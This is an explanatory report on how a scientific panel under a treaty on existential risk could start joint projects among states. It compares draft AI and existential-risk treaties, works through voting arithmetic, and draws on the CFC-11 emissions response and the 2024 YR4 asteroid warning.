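# Cooperation projects led by a scientific panel under a treaty on existential risk

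## What a panel-led cooperation project is

A panel-led cooperation project is joint work by several states that responds to the findings of a scientific panel, a standing group of experts that advises the members of a treaty. The project starts when the panel finds that governments measure a danger badly or have weak defences against it, and some or all of the member states agree to fix the problem together. It has a defined task, a budget, a list of participants and an end product, unlike a general promise to cooperate.

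For example, a panel might report that national laboratories given the same unknown virus disagree about whether it was engineered. Twelve of the treaty's members could then agree to run identical samples through their laboratories for three years and split the cost. At the end, they would publish a common test method that every other member may use.

### Existential and global catastrophic risks

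An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. This definition follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the term and wrote in 2002 of outcomes that would destroy intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Several rival wordings are in use, and *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025) finds that none of them is settled. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of severe global harm from which humanity might still recover. Some writers count existential risks as the extreme cases of global catastrophic risk.

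Global catastrophic risk is usually shorthand for the risk of an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) use this threshold in *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a briefing note for the UN's disaster risk office, but acknowledge that it is arbitrary. Other researchers prefer 25%. No event in recent history meets either threshold. Stauffer and colleagues estimate that COVID-19 killed 6 to 20 million people, around 0.1% of humanity. Even the highest estimate for the 1918 influenza, 100 million deaths, is 5.4% of the world's population at the time. A panel on these risks would therefore have very few past cases to study.

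Lists of the hazards vary, but most include nuclear war, natural and engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts, very large volcanic eruptions, climate change and AI. A 2022 US law, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, gives much the same list, though Sundaram and Mani find its criteria unclear. Stauffer and colleagues tried to be more systematic, starting from a UN catalogue of 302 hazards. They used a literature review, 254 survey responses and two expert consultations to pick out those that could escalate into a global or existential catastrophe. They identified ten, including deadly pandemics, nuclear winter, volcanic gases and international armed conflict. They then added climate change and AI as processes that can create or amplify other hazards. Asteroid impact is not among the ten, although they say elsewhere that it could cause extinction directly.

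Estimates for a single hazard can also differ widely. The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk from volcanic eruptions this century at 1 in 10,000, while Cassidy and Mani argued in 2022 that it is as high as 1 in 6. Part of the gap arises because Ord was estimating the chance of an existential catastrophe, whereas Cassidy and Mani meant the chance of another eruption large enough to threaten civilisation. Better monitoring could reduce any remaining disagreement, so this would be a natural starting point for a joint project.

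### The parts of a treaty body

A state that has bound itself to a treaty is a party to it. The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the treaty behind the Paris Agreement, has the usual parts and is a convenient model. Its parties normally meet every year as the conference of the parties, which Article 7 of the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention* calls the "supreme body". The conference reviews how the parties are carrying out the treaty, creates the subsidiary bodies it needs and guides them. It also adopts their procedural and financial rules, which it must do by consensus, meaning that no state formally objects.

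The secretariat is the permanent office that arranges meetings, compiles and passes on reports, and helps parties, especially developing countries, supply the required information. According to the text of Article 8 reproduced by United Nations University, it may also enter into contracts, but only under the overall guidance of the conference.

Article 9 of the *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (UNFCCC) sets up a scientific panel called the Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice. Its members are government representatives with relevant expertise, and any party may take part. This panel too works under the guidance of the conference and regularly reports to it.

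The parties, sitting as the conference, therefore instruct the panel and the secretariat. The panel can report its findings and recommend a response, but it cannot order a party to open a laboratory or the secretariat to sign a contract. In the invented case of the virus tests, the panel would report that the laboratories disagree, governments would decide to act, the secretariat might place the contracts, and national laboratories would do the work.

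Governments do not all have to act together. When two or more parties to the climate convention ask, its conference helps them coordinate measures they have adopted. A treaty on existential risk could go further and allow opt-in projects, which only the states that join carry out and pay for. The twelve states with the virus samples are running an opt-in project.

Some panels stand outside any treaty. Pia Kohler (2022), in *Science-Policy Interfaces*, distinguishes subsidiary panels, where the parties to a treaty set the agenda, from stand-alone panels, which have their own governing bodies. The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) is a stand-alone panel. Governments still control it, because its plenary is open to every UN member state and was designed to decide generally by consensus of government representatives. The basic organs also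 vary little between panels. When the UN Environment Programme (UNEP 2023) reviewed five such scientific bodies, each had a decision-making body, some form of administrative and scientific oversight, working bodies and a secretariat.

### Assessing, advising and organising

The panel assesses when it reviews research that others have already done, and advises when it answers a question from the conference or another body. It organises when it starts new work by drawing up a programme, finding laboratories or agencies to carry it out and coordinating their efforts.

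Most panels assess and advise but do not organise projects. According to United Nations University (2025), the most common mechanism in the multilateral system is an institution that synthesises scientific evidence for policymakers without prescribing policy. The UN's panel on climate science does not run models or take measurements (IPCC, 2024). The 40-member panel on AI that the General Assembly set up in August 2025 also has the task of synthesising existing research (UN General Assembly, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, 2025). Bressler and Alstott (2023), in *The International Panel on Global Catastrophic Risks (IPGCR)*, propose a panel that would synthesise research on the whole range of global catastrophic risks.

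The climate convention's own science body comes somewhat closer to organising research. Besides assessing knowledge and answering questions, it advises on scientific programmes and international research cooperation, so it can tell governments which joint research seems worth doing. But Article 5 gives the parties the duty to support programmes for "defining, conducting, assessing and financing research".

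Governments argued over this boundary when they designed IPBES at a meeting in Busan, South Korea, in June 2010. The Asia-Pacific Network for Global Change Research (APN) recorded that delegates discussed four options for the platform's role in generating knowledge. Under one, the platform would only identify and rank the information that policymakers need. Under another, it would also hold discussions to encourage others to produce that information. The latter prevailed. The text that South Korea's UN ambassador sent to the General Assembly lets the platform "catalyse efforts to generate new knowledge" through dialogue with scientific organisations, policymakers and funders, but says it "should not directly undertake new research" (Park, 2010, *Request for the inclusion of a supplementary item in the agenda*).

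There is a case for such restraint. United Nations University argues that keeping assessment separate from regulation preserves scientific credibility. That argument applies only partly here, because organising research is not regulation. But a panel that runs projects has an interest in reporting gaps that its own projects could fill, and it may later have to assess its own results.

One way around this is to give the jobs to separate bodies. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal for an AI treaty, suggests a commission for scientific advice, a separate lab for joint AI research, and a council to make the key political decisions. This division has a precedent in UNEP (1998), which treated assessment processes, advisory bodies and environmental observing systems as separate kinds of institution.

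At least one treaty gives a scientific body the power to organise research. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, a marine research body founded in Copenhagen in 1902, received a new constitution in 1964, printed in full in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Convention for the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea* (1968). It requires the Council to "draw up programmes" and to organise, in agreement with the parties, any research that appears necessary. The parties undertake to help carry out the programmes and contribute to an annual budget. Each party has one vote, and a simple majority settles most questions. The first 17 parties included the Soviet Union and Poland as well as the United Kingdom, France and West Germany.

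This precedent is limited because the Council consists of national delegates, whom experts may assist, so states hold the power to organise research. The parties also promise to help only "wherever possible", which leaves a reluctant government a good deal of room to withhold help. Still, the convention shows that states on both sides of the Cold War could accept a standing duty to organise research.

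For most panels, starting projects would be an added power. A new treaty could grant it from the outset. Under a treaty like the climate convention, the conference might also be able to add it later, since Article 9 allows it to elaborate the science body's functions.

### Kinds of project

What a panel proposes will depend on what it finds lacking. The main possibilities are these:

- In shared monitoring, states watch for a hazard with common instruments or standards, and the product is a pooled set of data or an early warning.
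- In joint tests of verification methods, specialists from several states try out ways of checking that parties keep their promises, and they end with a method whose error rate all sides know.
- Safety research produces published findings and techniques, such as a safer laboratory procedure or a better way to test an AI system.
- A stockpile gives its members a reserve of vaccines, medicines, equipment or food, together with rules for releasing it.
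- Training produces people who can run the instruments, laboratories or inspections in countries that have too few of them.
- An exercise, in which officials rehearse their response to a simulated emergency, produces a list of the points at which the plan failed.

Asteroid defence already includes some of this work. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024), a survey first written in 2019, describes reasonably good international coverage of monitoring, early warning and research into deflecting an asteroid. A UN committee on outer space is at the centre of this work, but experts in national space agencies and research institutions do most of it. One group, the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, admits only participants that can contribute to space missions. The UN's space office acts as its permanent secretariat, which Rhodes and Kemp connect with the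 worry that a major partner might withdraw. They find much less preparation for an actual impact, which general disaster relief would mostly have to handle.

### Treaties and evidence

No general treaty on existential risk exists. States have dealt with each hazard separately, as Sundaram and Mani describe. The main agreements include the Paris Agreement for climate change, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and other arms control agreements for nuclear weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention for biological threats (European Leadership Network, 2025).

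These arrangements vary greatly in strength. At the time of Rhodes and Kemp's survey, the organisation that oversees the ban on chemical weapons had around 500 staff, an annual budget of about €70 million and a system of inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention had a support unit of three people and no verification system, because negotiations to create one had failed in the early 2000s. Rhodes and Kemp also found no central body with the power to foresee global catastrophic risks or coordinate responses to them. A treaty on a hazard does not necessarily deal with its worst forms. Biosecurity and nuclear weapons are among the better governed areas, but Sundaram and Mani consider it unclear whether even their rules take account of extreme scenarios.

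Manfred Kohler, the founder of the Regulatory Institute, argued in The Regulatory Review's *The Need for Global Protections Against Existential Risks* that international law lacks an adequate mechanism to compel states to cooperate on these risks. To close this gap, the institute has drafted a Convention on Existential Risks. Other draft agreements cover a single hazard, such as the 15 articles on AI in the *Summary* (2026) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

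No general treaty on existential risk is in force, so no panel has ever started a project under one, and the evidence is indirect. Draft treaties propose powers for a panel, but they cannot establish what governments would accept. The history of the IPCC and other scientific bodies shows what states do with expert findings, mostly in fields where extinction is not the main concern. Joint research between rival states gives some idea of how far cooperation can go when trust is low. Theory and experiments on collective action are relevant to who would pay and who would join, because each state gains from the others' efforts whether or not it contributes. However, the volunteers in these experiments play for small sums and do not have to answer to a parliament.

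## What powers the proposed treaties give a scientific panel

Most draft treaties against existential risk give scientific experts a role, usually judging how serious a danger is. Few drafts let experts start joint work, and most do not specify who would pay for it. The most detailed designs concern AI, so they might need changes to suit pandemics or asteroids.

### Kohler's proposal and the draft convention

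Manfred Kohler proposed one of the most general schemes in a June 2020 essay in The Regulatory Review. A panel would identify urgent existential risks by a qualified majority, which is a threshold higher than a simple majority, such as two thirds. Every party to the treaty would then have to counter those risks on its own territory. A party that could not do this alone would have to ask other parties for help. If a party refused to act, the others could use all necessary lawful means to compel it.

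Kohler calls a risk urgent if the cost of reducing it, or of building resilience to it, rises quickly over time, or if it is about to become unmanageable. An epidemic spreading from one country easily fits this definition, but the background risk of a very large volcanic eruption probably does not, because delaying action by a year changes little.

The essay does not specify whether the panel's voting members would be experts or representatives of the parties. If they were experts, perhaps two dozen scientists could vote to place a legal duty on every member government, whereas state representatives would be governments imposing the duty on one another after the usual political bargaining.

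Neither version gives the panel a budget or the power to start projects. Joint work would come mainly from the duty to seek help. For example, a state without a high-security laboratory might have to ask its neighbours to analyse a dangerous virus. Kohler included this duty because some governments refuse foreign help out of pride or concern for their sovereignty, even when they cannot deal with a danger themselves.

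Kohler concedes that the duty to seek help and the right to compel both conflict with existing international law. A new treaty also cannot override an older one unless all parties to the older one agree. Kohler therefore proposes an "existential risk sanction clause", which states would add to their other treaties, on any subject, whenever they amended them. The clause would let a state suspend its obligations to another signatory that failed to act against an urgent existential risk. If some signatories rejected the clause, Kohler proposes that the rest replace the old agreement with a new one among themselves. One major power could start this process alone by asking for the clause in its own agreements.

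This would give states a strong reason not to refuse, but it could do a lot of damage. A dispute over laboratory safety might end a trade or fisheries agreement that works well. Kohler also does not say who would decide that a state had failed to act.

Kohler's Regulatory Institute later invited comments on its draft Convention on Existential Risks. The institute argues that new existential risks can appear at any time, while treaties take many years to negotiate. A general convention would already be in place when a new danger emerged, and it would also cover combinations of risks that fall between existing treaties. The institute hopes that states would give up more sovereignty for human survival than for ordinary risks. It also worries about places beyond effective state control. For example, a laboratory on a ship flying the flag of a weak state could edit genes on the high seas without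 real supervision.

A general treaty on existential risk depends heavily on its method of identifying risks because, unlike under a treaty on a single hazard, somebody still has to decide whether a new danger counts.

### Panels and laboratories in other drafts

Proposals that cover several dangers at once date back to at least 2013, when Wilson called for an international regulatory regime to prevent disasters from bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI in *Minimizing global catastrophic and existential risks from emerging technologies through international law*.

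The panel on global catastrophic risks that Bressler and Alstott propose would have no power to run projects. A UN General Assembly resolution, not a treaty, would create it. Volunteer experts from universities, industry and government would write its reports and recommend ways to avoid or reduce each danger, including measures that nobody has yet tried. Each participating state would have one delegate. A new report would need 90% approval from the delegates to go ahead, and each line of its summary for policymakers would later need 90% support. Delegates would have one month to vote on a new topic, and those who missed the deadline would not count for or against it. The 90% threshold is easier to meet than the consensus that the IPCC requires, because if 190 states voted, 19 could object without stopping a report.

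*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, written by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, proposes a scientific commission, a political council and a joint laboratory. The commission would assess how dangerous different types of AI system are and advise the council, which would set the limits of acceptable risk and the priorities for joint AI development. The laboratory would build and run systems that are too risky for any company or single country to develop, but only if a separate standards agency recommended it and the council authorised it. The commission could advise the council on this work but would have no formal part in starting it. The laboratory would also do safety research on behalf of the whole world, for which the proposal lists no approval step.

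*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a similar laboratory in the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, which Tolga Bilge proposed in 2023. The treaty would also create an international commission. The laboratory would study AI safety, including the alignment problem, which is the difficulty of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. It would also develop all models trained with between 10²³ and 2.5 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), a count of the calculations that training requires. Nobody could develop a model above the upper limit. The laboratory's field would be very wide, since the lower limit is a hundredth of the 10²⁵ FLOP above which the EU's AI Act treats general-purpose models as a systemic risk. An open letter, *Urging an International AI Treaty*, calls for a comparable "CERN for AI Safety",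 named after the European particle physics laboratory.

Scholefield and colleagues' own proposal, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, makes no exception for a joint laboratory. It relies on AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models in countries such as the UK and Japan. The institutes would set the amount of computing power above which a model needs scrutiny. If they found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the states would have to ensure that its development paused. Scholefield and colleagues think the treaty would need both the United States and China to be effective. When they wrote, China had no official institute, but five Chinese organisations did similar work between them. The parties would therefore have to agree on who could make such findings for China.

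*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) gives an expert agency more power, but the parties would promise only to negotiate in good faith to set it up. The agency would research how to control very powerful AI and adjust two limits on computing power, initially 10²¹ FLOP for regulation and 10²⁴ FLOP for a ban. The ban could end if the agency found compelling evidence that it could safely build AI at or above the human level. But the parties would also meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limits, and the draft does not specify whose decision would stand if they and the agency disagreed.

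MIRI's draft agreement (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is mainly a prohibition. A coalition led by the United States and China would halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. MIRI explains that the parties would not have to enforce the ban on outsiders but would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to do so. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an annotated version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites the protocol on blinding laser weapons as a precedent for banning a dangerous technology before it exists.

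Under *Article III* of the draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, each party owes a fixed share of the regular budget of an agency called ISIA. Parties may also make voluntary contributions for AI safety research, test facilities and joint activities, so joint work would depend at least partly on such contributions. The article also lets a majority of the members present and voting decide on a proposed change if ISIA's Executive Council cannot reach consensus within 24 hours.

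| Design | Expert body | Power over joint work | Who approves | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohler | Panel of experts or state representatives | None, but it identifies urgent risks | The panel, by qualified majority, for its findings | No rule |
| Bressler and Alstott | Volunteers from universities, industry and government | Recommends | 90% of voting delegates | Developed countries on a working group's board fund its staff |
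| *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* | Scientific commission | Advises, while a separate laboratory does research | Political council | No rule |
| Scholefield and colleagues | AI safety institutes | None, but they set thresholds and judge models | The institutes judge, and states carry out pauses | No rule |
| Miotti | Agency still to be negotiated | Does its own research | Left to the negotiations | No rule |
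| MIRI's draft | ISIA, an international agency | Supports research and joint activities | Executive Council, for proposed changes | Assessed contributions, plus voluntary ones for research and joint activities |

Several of these designs give experts more say over what states must forbid than over their joint projects. For example, an institute's finding can oblige governments to pause an AI model, but no expert body in the table has a clear power to make them fund a study. This may be because many of these drafts are meant to stop or slow the development of AI. A treaty on pandemics or asteroids would probably put more weight on joint monitoring and research.

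### Four levels of power

A treaty could give its panel any of four powers over joint work. In the invented case of the virus tests, a panel that wanted the laboratories to compare their results could:

1. recommend the comparison, which governments would be free to ignore
2. propose it to the conference of the parties, which would have to vote on it
3. propose it with a deadline, after which it would go ahead unless enough parties had objected
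4. decide on it and pay for it from the panel's own budget

The power to recommend is the easiest to obtain. Bressler and Alstott think the General Assembly could create their panel without much difficulty, because most of its resolutions pass without a vote and the panel would cost little. They use the IPCC as a guide to the cost and put its budget at roughly $4.5 million a year. A panel that only gives advice also avoids the conflict of interest that comes with running projects.

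The drawback is that nobody has to respond to the panel's recommendations. Under a five-year reporting cycle like the one Bressler and Alstott propose, the panel could describe the same disagreement between laboratories twice in a decade without any government offering to resolve it. A treaty could reduce this problem with little extra work by requiring the conference to answer each recommendation within a year and give reasons for any refusal.

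If the panel can force a vote, governments keep control of the money but can no longer ignore its proposals. The panel also has to turn a general concern into a plan that states could approve, with a budget and a timetable. CIGI's proposal has a similar arrangement for its joint laboratory, where an agency recommends and the council authorises, but that agency is not the scientific commission. The main disadvantage is delay. A conference that meets once a year might need two meetings to approve the virus tests, and Kohler's urgent risks are those for which delay is harmful. MIRI's 24-hour rule could shorten the last stage, but only if the members can meet at short notice.

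Votes may also change what the panel proposes. Experts who want their proposals to pass will learn which projects governments like, and may then avoid a useful but awkward one, such as a test that could embarrass a powerful member.

Adoption without objection is faster because silence counts as agreement. None of the drafts in the table applies this rule to joint projects, but the 1974 convention on safety at sea uses it for most technical amendments, which take effect after a set period unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. If one objection is enough to block a decision, the rule amounts to consensus with a deadline, but if it takes a third of the parties, the rule resembles a two-thirds vote in which every absent state is counted as a yes. Bressler and Alstott instead leave a delegate who misses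 the deadline out of the count.

The case against this rule is strongest for projects that need money. A small foreign ministry may miss the deadline to object and then owe a share of the cost of a project it never considered. In many countries only parliament can authorise spending, so a government could not release the funds just by staying silent. Some states would probably protect themselves by objecting to everything. The rule is better suited to work that needs little new money, such as a common standard for handling virus samples.

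A panel that can approve and fund projects without a vote of member governments can act within weeks. It can also study dangers that a member government would prefer to ignore. For example, an influential state might use a vote to block a comparison of laboratories if its own had the worst results, but it could not easily stop a panel that had its own funds. The agency Miotti proposes would have some of this freedom, since it would do research and adjust the treaty's limits itself.

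Governments are unlikely to grant such a power widely. The R Street Institute's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* argues that a worldwide regulatory authority for AI is unwise and unlikely to work, because no major power will restrict itself while its rivals press ahead. This objection to bans and global control has less force against a modest research budget, which would not stop any state from developing a technology. Even so, a panel with its own budget depends on states to keep funding it, and they could punish an unwelcome project by withholding the next year's money.

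### Expert authority over public money

A more basic objection is that experts have no right to spend public money as they see fit, because voters cannot remove them and the choice between projects is partly moral. Science can help estimate the chance of an engineered pandemic, but it cannot determine how much a country should spend to reduce it when the same money would build hospitals. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of research on existential risk, makes the related argument that scholars should be open about the moral and empirical assumptions in their risk analyses and make the field's judgements more democratic.

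One reply is that elected governments often delegate such choices. Many parliaments vote a total sum for research and let a research council pick the projects. Treaty members could likewise give the panel a small fund with a fixed ceiling and let it pick the projects. They could also appoint panel members for limited terms and require a public account of each project. Treaty members would vote on any spending above the ceiling.

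Another reply, from CIGI's proposal, is to separate the scientific question from the political one. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would have scientists estimate how much risk an AI system poses, while a representative political process decides how much risk is acceptable. The separation is incomplete because, when scientists disagree, the proposal would base decisions on the most cautious reasonable estimate, and preferring caution is a political choice. The parties would therefore have to write that rule into the treaty rather than leave it to the experts.

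Defenders of expert bodies can also argue that an international panel might well be more accountable than the people who now make the main decisions about new AI systems. Cass-Beggs and colleagues note that this group is small and unrepresentative. But the argument works only for dangers that private companies create, because for asteroids and natural pandemics the alternative to the panel is usually a government.

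These replies make a reasonable case for a small fund under the panel's control, but not for an open-ended power to spend, because the moral choices become more serious as the sums grow. A pilot study of twenty virus samples requires little commitment, whereas a permanent network of laboratories would compete with other public services for money for years.

### Consensus, majorities and opt-in projects

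Under any of the powers that involve the parties, the outcome depends on how many of them must agree. Suppose that a treaty has 190 parties and that each of them, independently of the others, has a 1% chance of objecting to a project. Each party then has a 99% chance of letting it pass. The chance that all 190 let it pass is 0.99 multiplied by itself 190 times:

0.99¹⁹⁰ ≈ 0.15

Consensus therefore succeeds only about 15% of the time, even though each party is almost certain to agree. For it to succeed half the time, each party's chance of objecting would have to fall to about 1 in 275.

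A two-thirds vote needs 127 of the 190 parties, so a project can pass with up to 63 objections. If each party has a 1% chance of objecting, about two are expected to object, and the project almost always passes. The table also includes the 90% rule that Bressler and Alstott propose for reports, and it assumes that every party votes.

| Each party's chance of objecting | Consensus succeeds | 90% vote succeeds | Two-thirds vote succeeds |
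|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 83% | Almost always | Almost always |
| 1% | 15% | Almost always | Almost always |
| 10% | Almost never | 56% | Almost always |
| 25% | Almost never | Almost never | More than 99% |

Consensus is even less likely when it must be reached repeatedly. If the virus tests needed a new consensus on their budget in each of three years, and the yearly decisions were also independent, the chance of reaching consensus all three times would be about 0.3%.

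Allies and regional groups often take a common position instead of deciding independently. This makes consensus more likely because there are fewer separate decisions that could lead to an objection. If the 190 parties formed ten blocs of 19, and each bloc had a 1% chance of objecting, consensus would succeed about 90% of the time. Blocs make a two-thirds vote less likely to succeed, since 64 states acting together can defeat it. If even one government has a 50% chance of objecting, consensus can succeed at most half the time, however willing the others are.

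Diplomats also bargain before a meeting, finding out who might object and changing the text, so a proposal that reaches the final session has a much better chance than the simple calculation implies. These changes often weaken the project. A state may also threaten to veto a proposal it doesn't strongly oppose in order to win a concession on something else. The 15% figure illustrates how quickly small risks of refusal add up when everyone has a veto and nobody bargains, and is not a forecast of how often treaty bodies reach agreement.

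Under majority voting, a majority can approve a project that the outvoted states will not help with, and those states may own the laboratories or hold the data it needs.

Opt-in projects avoid the veto because a state that dislikes the work can stay out. The virus tests need twelve participants. If each of the 190 parties independently had a 10% chance of joining, at least twelve would join about 97% of the time. A project with so little support would have almost no chance under the consensus rule. Assuming independence is no more realistic here, but the comparison shows why it is easier to find a dozen willing states than to remove every objection.

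The treaty has to allow opt-in projects in advance. Otherwise the participating states may still need the whole conference's permission to use the secretariat or a common fund, which would restore the veto. Opt-in projects also fail if an essential state stays out. For example, a comparison of virus tests would be of limited use without the countries that do most of the relevant research.

An opt-in arrangement can only be a first step for bans and safety limits. Under CIGI's framework convention, states would sign each protocol separately, so a core group could adopt the AI safety protocol first. But Cass-Beggs and colleagues want that protocol to apply to every country eventually, because a single state outside it could develop a system that endangers all the others.

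## How a scientific finding becomes a joint project

A panel's finding leads to joint work only if somebody turns it into a plan and governments then pay for the plan. Seven steps usually separate the first sign of a problem from a result that the panel can use:

1. Somebody detects a gap or a threat, often a research group or monitoring station outside the panel. This step fails where nobody is measuring.
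2. The panel checks the evidence and states the finding, including how uncertain it is. A panel that reports only every few years may be too late, and a list of forty research needs in no order gives governments little to act on.
3. A panel member, the secretariat or an interested government writes a proposal. It needs a question, an end product, a cost and a lead state, meaning the government that will run the project. Often nobody has this job, so the finding stays a paragraph in a report.
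4. The parties adopt the proposal. Opponents can vote against it, but asking for another report is easier and delays it just as well.
5. Governments pledge money and staff. A common weakness is a pledge that covers equipment but not running costs.
6. Laboratories or agencies do the work. Most problems at this stage are practical, such as samples stuck at customs.
7. The results go back to the panel, which revises its assessment. This fails if the laboratories used incompatible methods or a government withholds its data.

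The order can vary. For example, a government may pay for a trial before the parties have adopted anything.

### CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out ozone-destroying chemicals, provides a well-documented example. CFC-11 was once common in insulating foam, refrigerators and aerosol cans, but its production should have ended worldwide by 2010. Without new production, the amount in the air should keep falling as the atmosphere breaks the gas down. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, scientists reported in 2018 that the concentration had fallen steadily from 2002 to 2012 but about 50% more slowly afterwards. Since countries were reporting almost no production, somebody was probably making the gas in secret.

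The scientists estimated the unexpected emissions at 13,000 tonnes a year, plus or minus 5,000. NOAA, the US agency where lead scientist Stephen Montzka worked, reported that the source was probably in East Asia.

The parties met about six months later, in November 2018. IISD, a research institute that covers environmental negotiations, reported that they agreed to "definitively quantify, locate and halt these emissions". In *Decision XXX/3*, they asked the treaty's Scientific Assessment Panel for a summary report in stages, with the final version due at their meeting two years later. They also asked a separate panel on technology and economics to look for possible sources. The parties encouraged governments to support more measurements, but set no budget.

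Finding the source of the unexpected CFC-11 emissions depended on existing monitoring stations. Mongabay's *The HFC challenge* (2021) credits two, on Jeju Island in South Korea and Hateruma Island in Japan, which belong to an international research network. Their data, published in 2019, traced at least 40 to 60% of the emissions to eastern China. Nobody could locate the rest because too few stations covered other regions. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, surveyed Chinese foam companies, and its briefing *Unexpected CFC-11 Emissions* reports that more than 85% of them confirmed using the gas. The agency also found that China's enforcement figures were too small to explain the emissions.

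Global CFC-11 emissions fell sharply between 2018 and 2019. The Ozone Secretariat credits the parties' swift response, which is plausible, although press coverage and Chinese enforcement over the same period may also have contributed. The fall came well before the panel's final report, which NOAA's *WMO Releases Final Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (2021) dates to 20 July 2021. Exposing the emissions therefore seems to have been enough to stop most of them without a joint project, and the project that followed was meant to detect future violations.

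The project began with a paper in which the panel described gaps in regional monitoring and set out an action plan. The parties welcomed the paper in *Decision XXXIII/4* in 2021 and asked the secretariat for options, suitable sites and costs by 2023. They received the first cost estimates in 2024.

The European Union paid for a trial on Bhola Island in Bangladesh. The University of Dhaka helped to collect air in flasks, and the University of Bristol analysed the samples from February 2023 to June 2025. The Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion* (2025) lists the lessons. A station needs a tower at least 30 metres high, reliable electricity, air conditioning, internet access, a road and security. Flasks have to clear customs. Laboratories need a common calibration scale so that their results can be compared, and the local partner has to be qualified and interested.

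| Date | Step | New money | Time since the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Scientists report the unexpected emissions | None | |
| November 2018 | Parties ask the panels to investigate | None | 6 months |
| 2019 | Existing stations trace much of the gas to eastern China | None | About 1 year |
| July 2021 | Panel's final report appears | None | 3 years |
| October 2021 | Parties ask for options, sites and costs | None | 3½ years |
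| 2022 | Trial in Bangladesh begins | EU funding | About 4 years |
| Late 2024 | Parties pay for studies of possible sites | $400,000 | 6½ years |
| July 2025 | EU announces a grant for monitoring | €4.5 million | 7 years |
| November 2025 | Parties extend the site studies | $100,000 | 7½ years |
| June 2026 | The treaty's Multilateral Fund sets money aside for stations | $11.05 million | 8 years |

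The two payments for site studies came from unspent cash in the treaty's trust fund, and the parties called both exceptional in *Decision XXXVI/1* and *Decision XXXVII/1*. The Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries comply with the treaty, set aside $9.25 million for three pilot projects. It added $1.8 million to keep three other stations running after a separate trust fund sets them up.

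Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision taken by the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2026), a host government must promise open access to the data, and it receives later instalments only if the station has provided that access. If the station closes or stops sharing data, the government must return the equipment. The fund covers running costs for up to five years and has not yet decided what happens afterwards. The committee asked for preparation proposals to be submitted to its 102nd meeting. At its present pace of about two meetings a year, that meeting would be in 2028, ten years after the original finding.

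Host countries also have to agree. A committee of scientists picked ten locations that would fill the largest gaps in monitoring and gave priority to five regions. One of its chairs then consulted Brazil, India, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Viet Nam. By July 2026, only Brazil, South Africa and Viet Nam had told the secretariat they were interested, according to *Enhancing the regional atmospheric monitoring of substances controlled by the Montreal Protocol* (2026). Each site also needs about six months of trial sampling, and usually more, before a permanent station makes sense.

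The delay matters because a similar problem has appeared with another gas, HFC-23. The Scientific Assessment Panel estimated from air measurements that the world emitted about 14,200 tonnes in 2023. The technology panel added up known industrial sources and got at most 3,700 tonnes. Neither panel can explain the difference, and the available regional measurements account for only about 43% of the global total.

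### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers had settled much of the procedure for a dangerous asteroid years before they needed it. Two bodies share the work. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which NASA coordinates, connects observatories and space institutions, and had 61 signatories from 28 countries in early 2025. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together space agencies that could investigate or deflect an asteroid. They began to work out common thresholds in 2015 and published them in SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018):

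| Response | Chance of impact | Size of asteroid | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | Above 1% | Above 10 m | No limit |
| Governments prepare on the ground | Above 10% | Above 20 m | Within 20 years |
| SMPAG starts to plan space missions | Above 1% | Above 50 m | Within 50 years |

The document gives a reason for each threshold. The 1% level for warnings is a compromise between alarming people needlessly and telling them too late. Preparation on the ground starts at 10% because by then astronomers can work out which places lie in the asteroid's path. The minimum size for ground preparation is low because an object only about 18 metres across caused surprising damage at Chelyabinsk in Russia in 2013. Planning for space missions starts at a lower probability because they ideally need decades of notice.

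A survey telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. Three centres, one at NASA, one at the European Space Agency and one in Italy, independently calculated its orbit and found a small chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032. Once all three agreed that the chance had passed 1%, the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) notified the UN on 29 January 2025 that it was 1.3%. The UN's space office told member states the next day. This was the first such notice outside an exercise, as Borzych (2025) recounts in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, a review for NASA.

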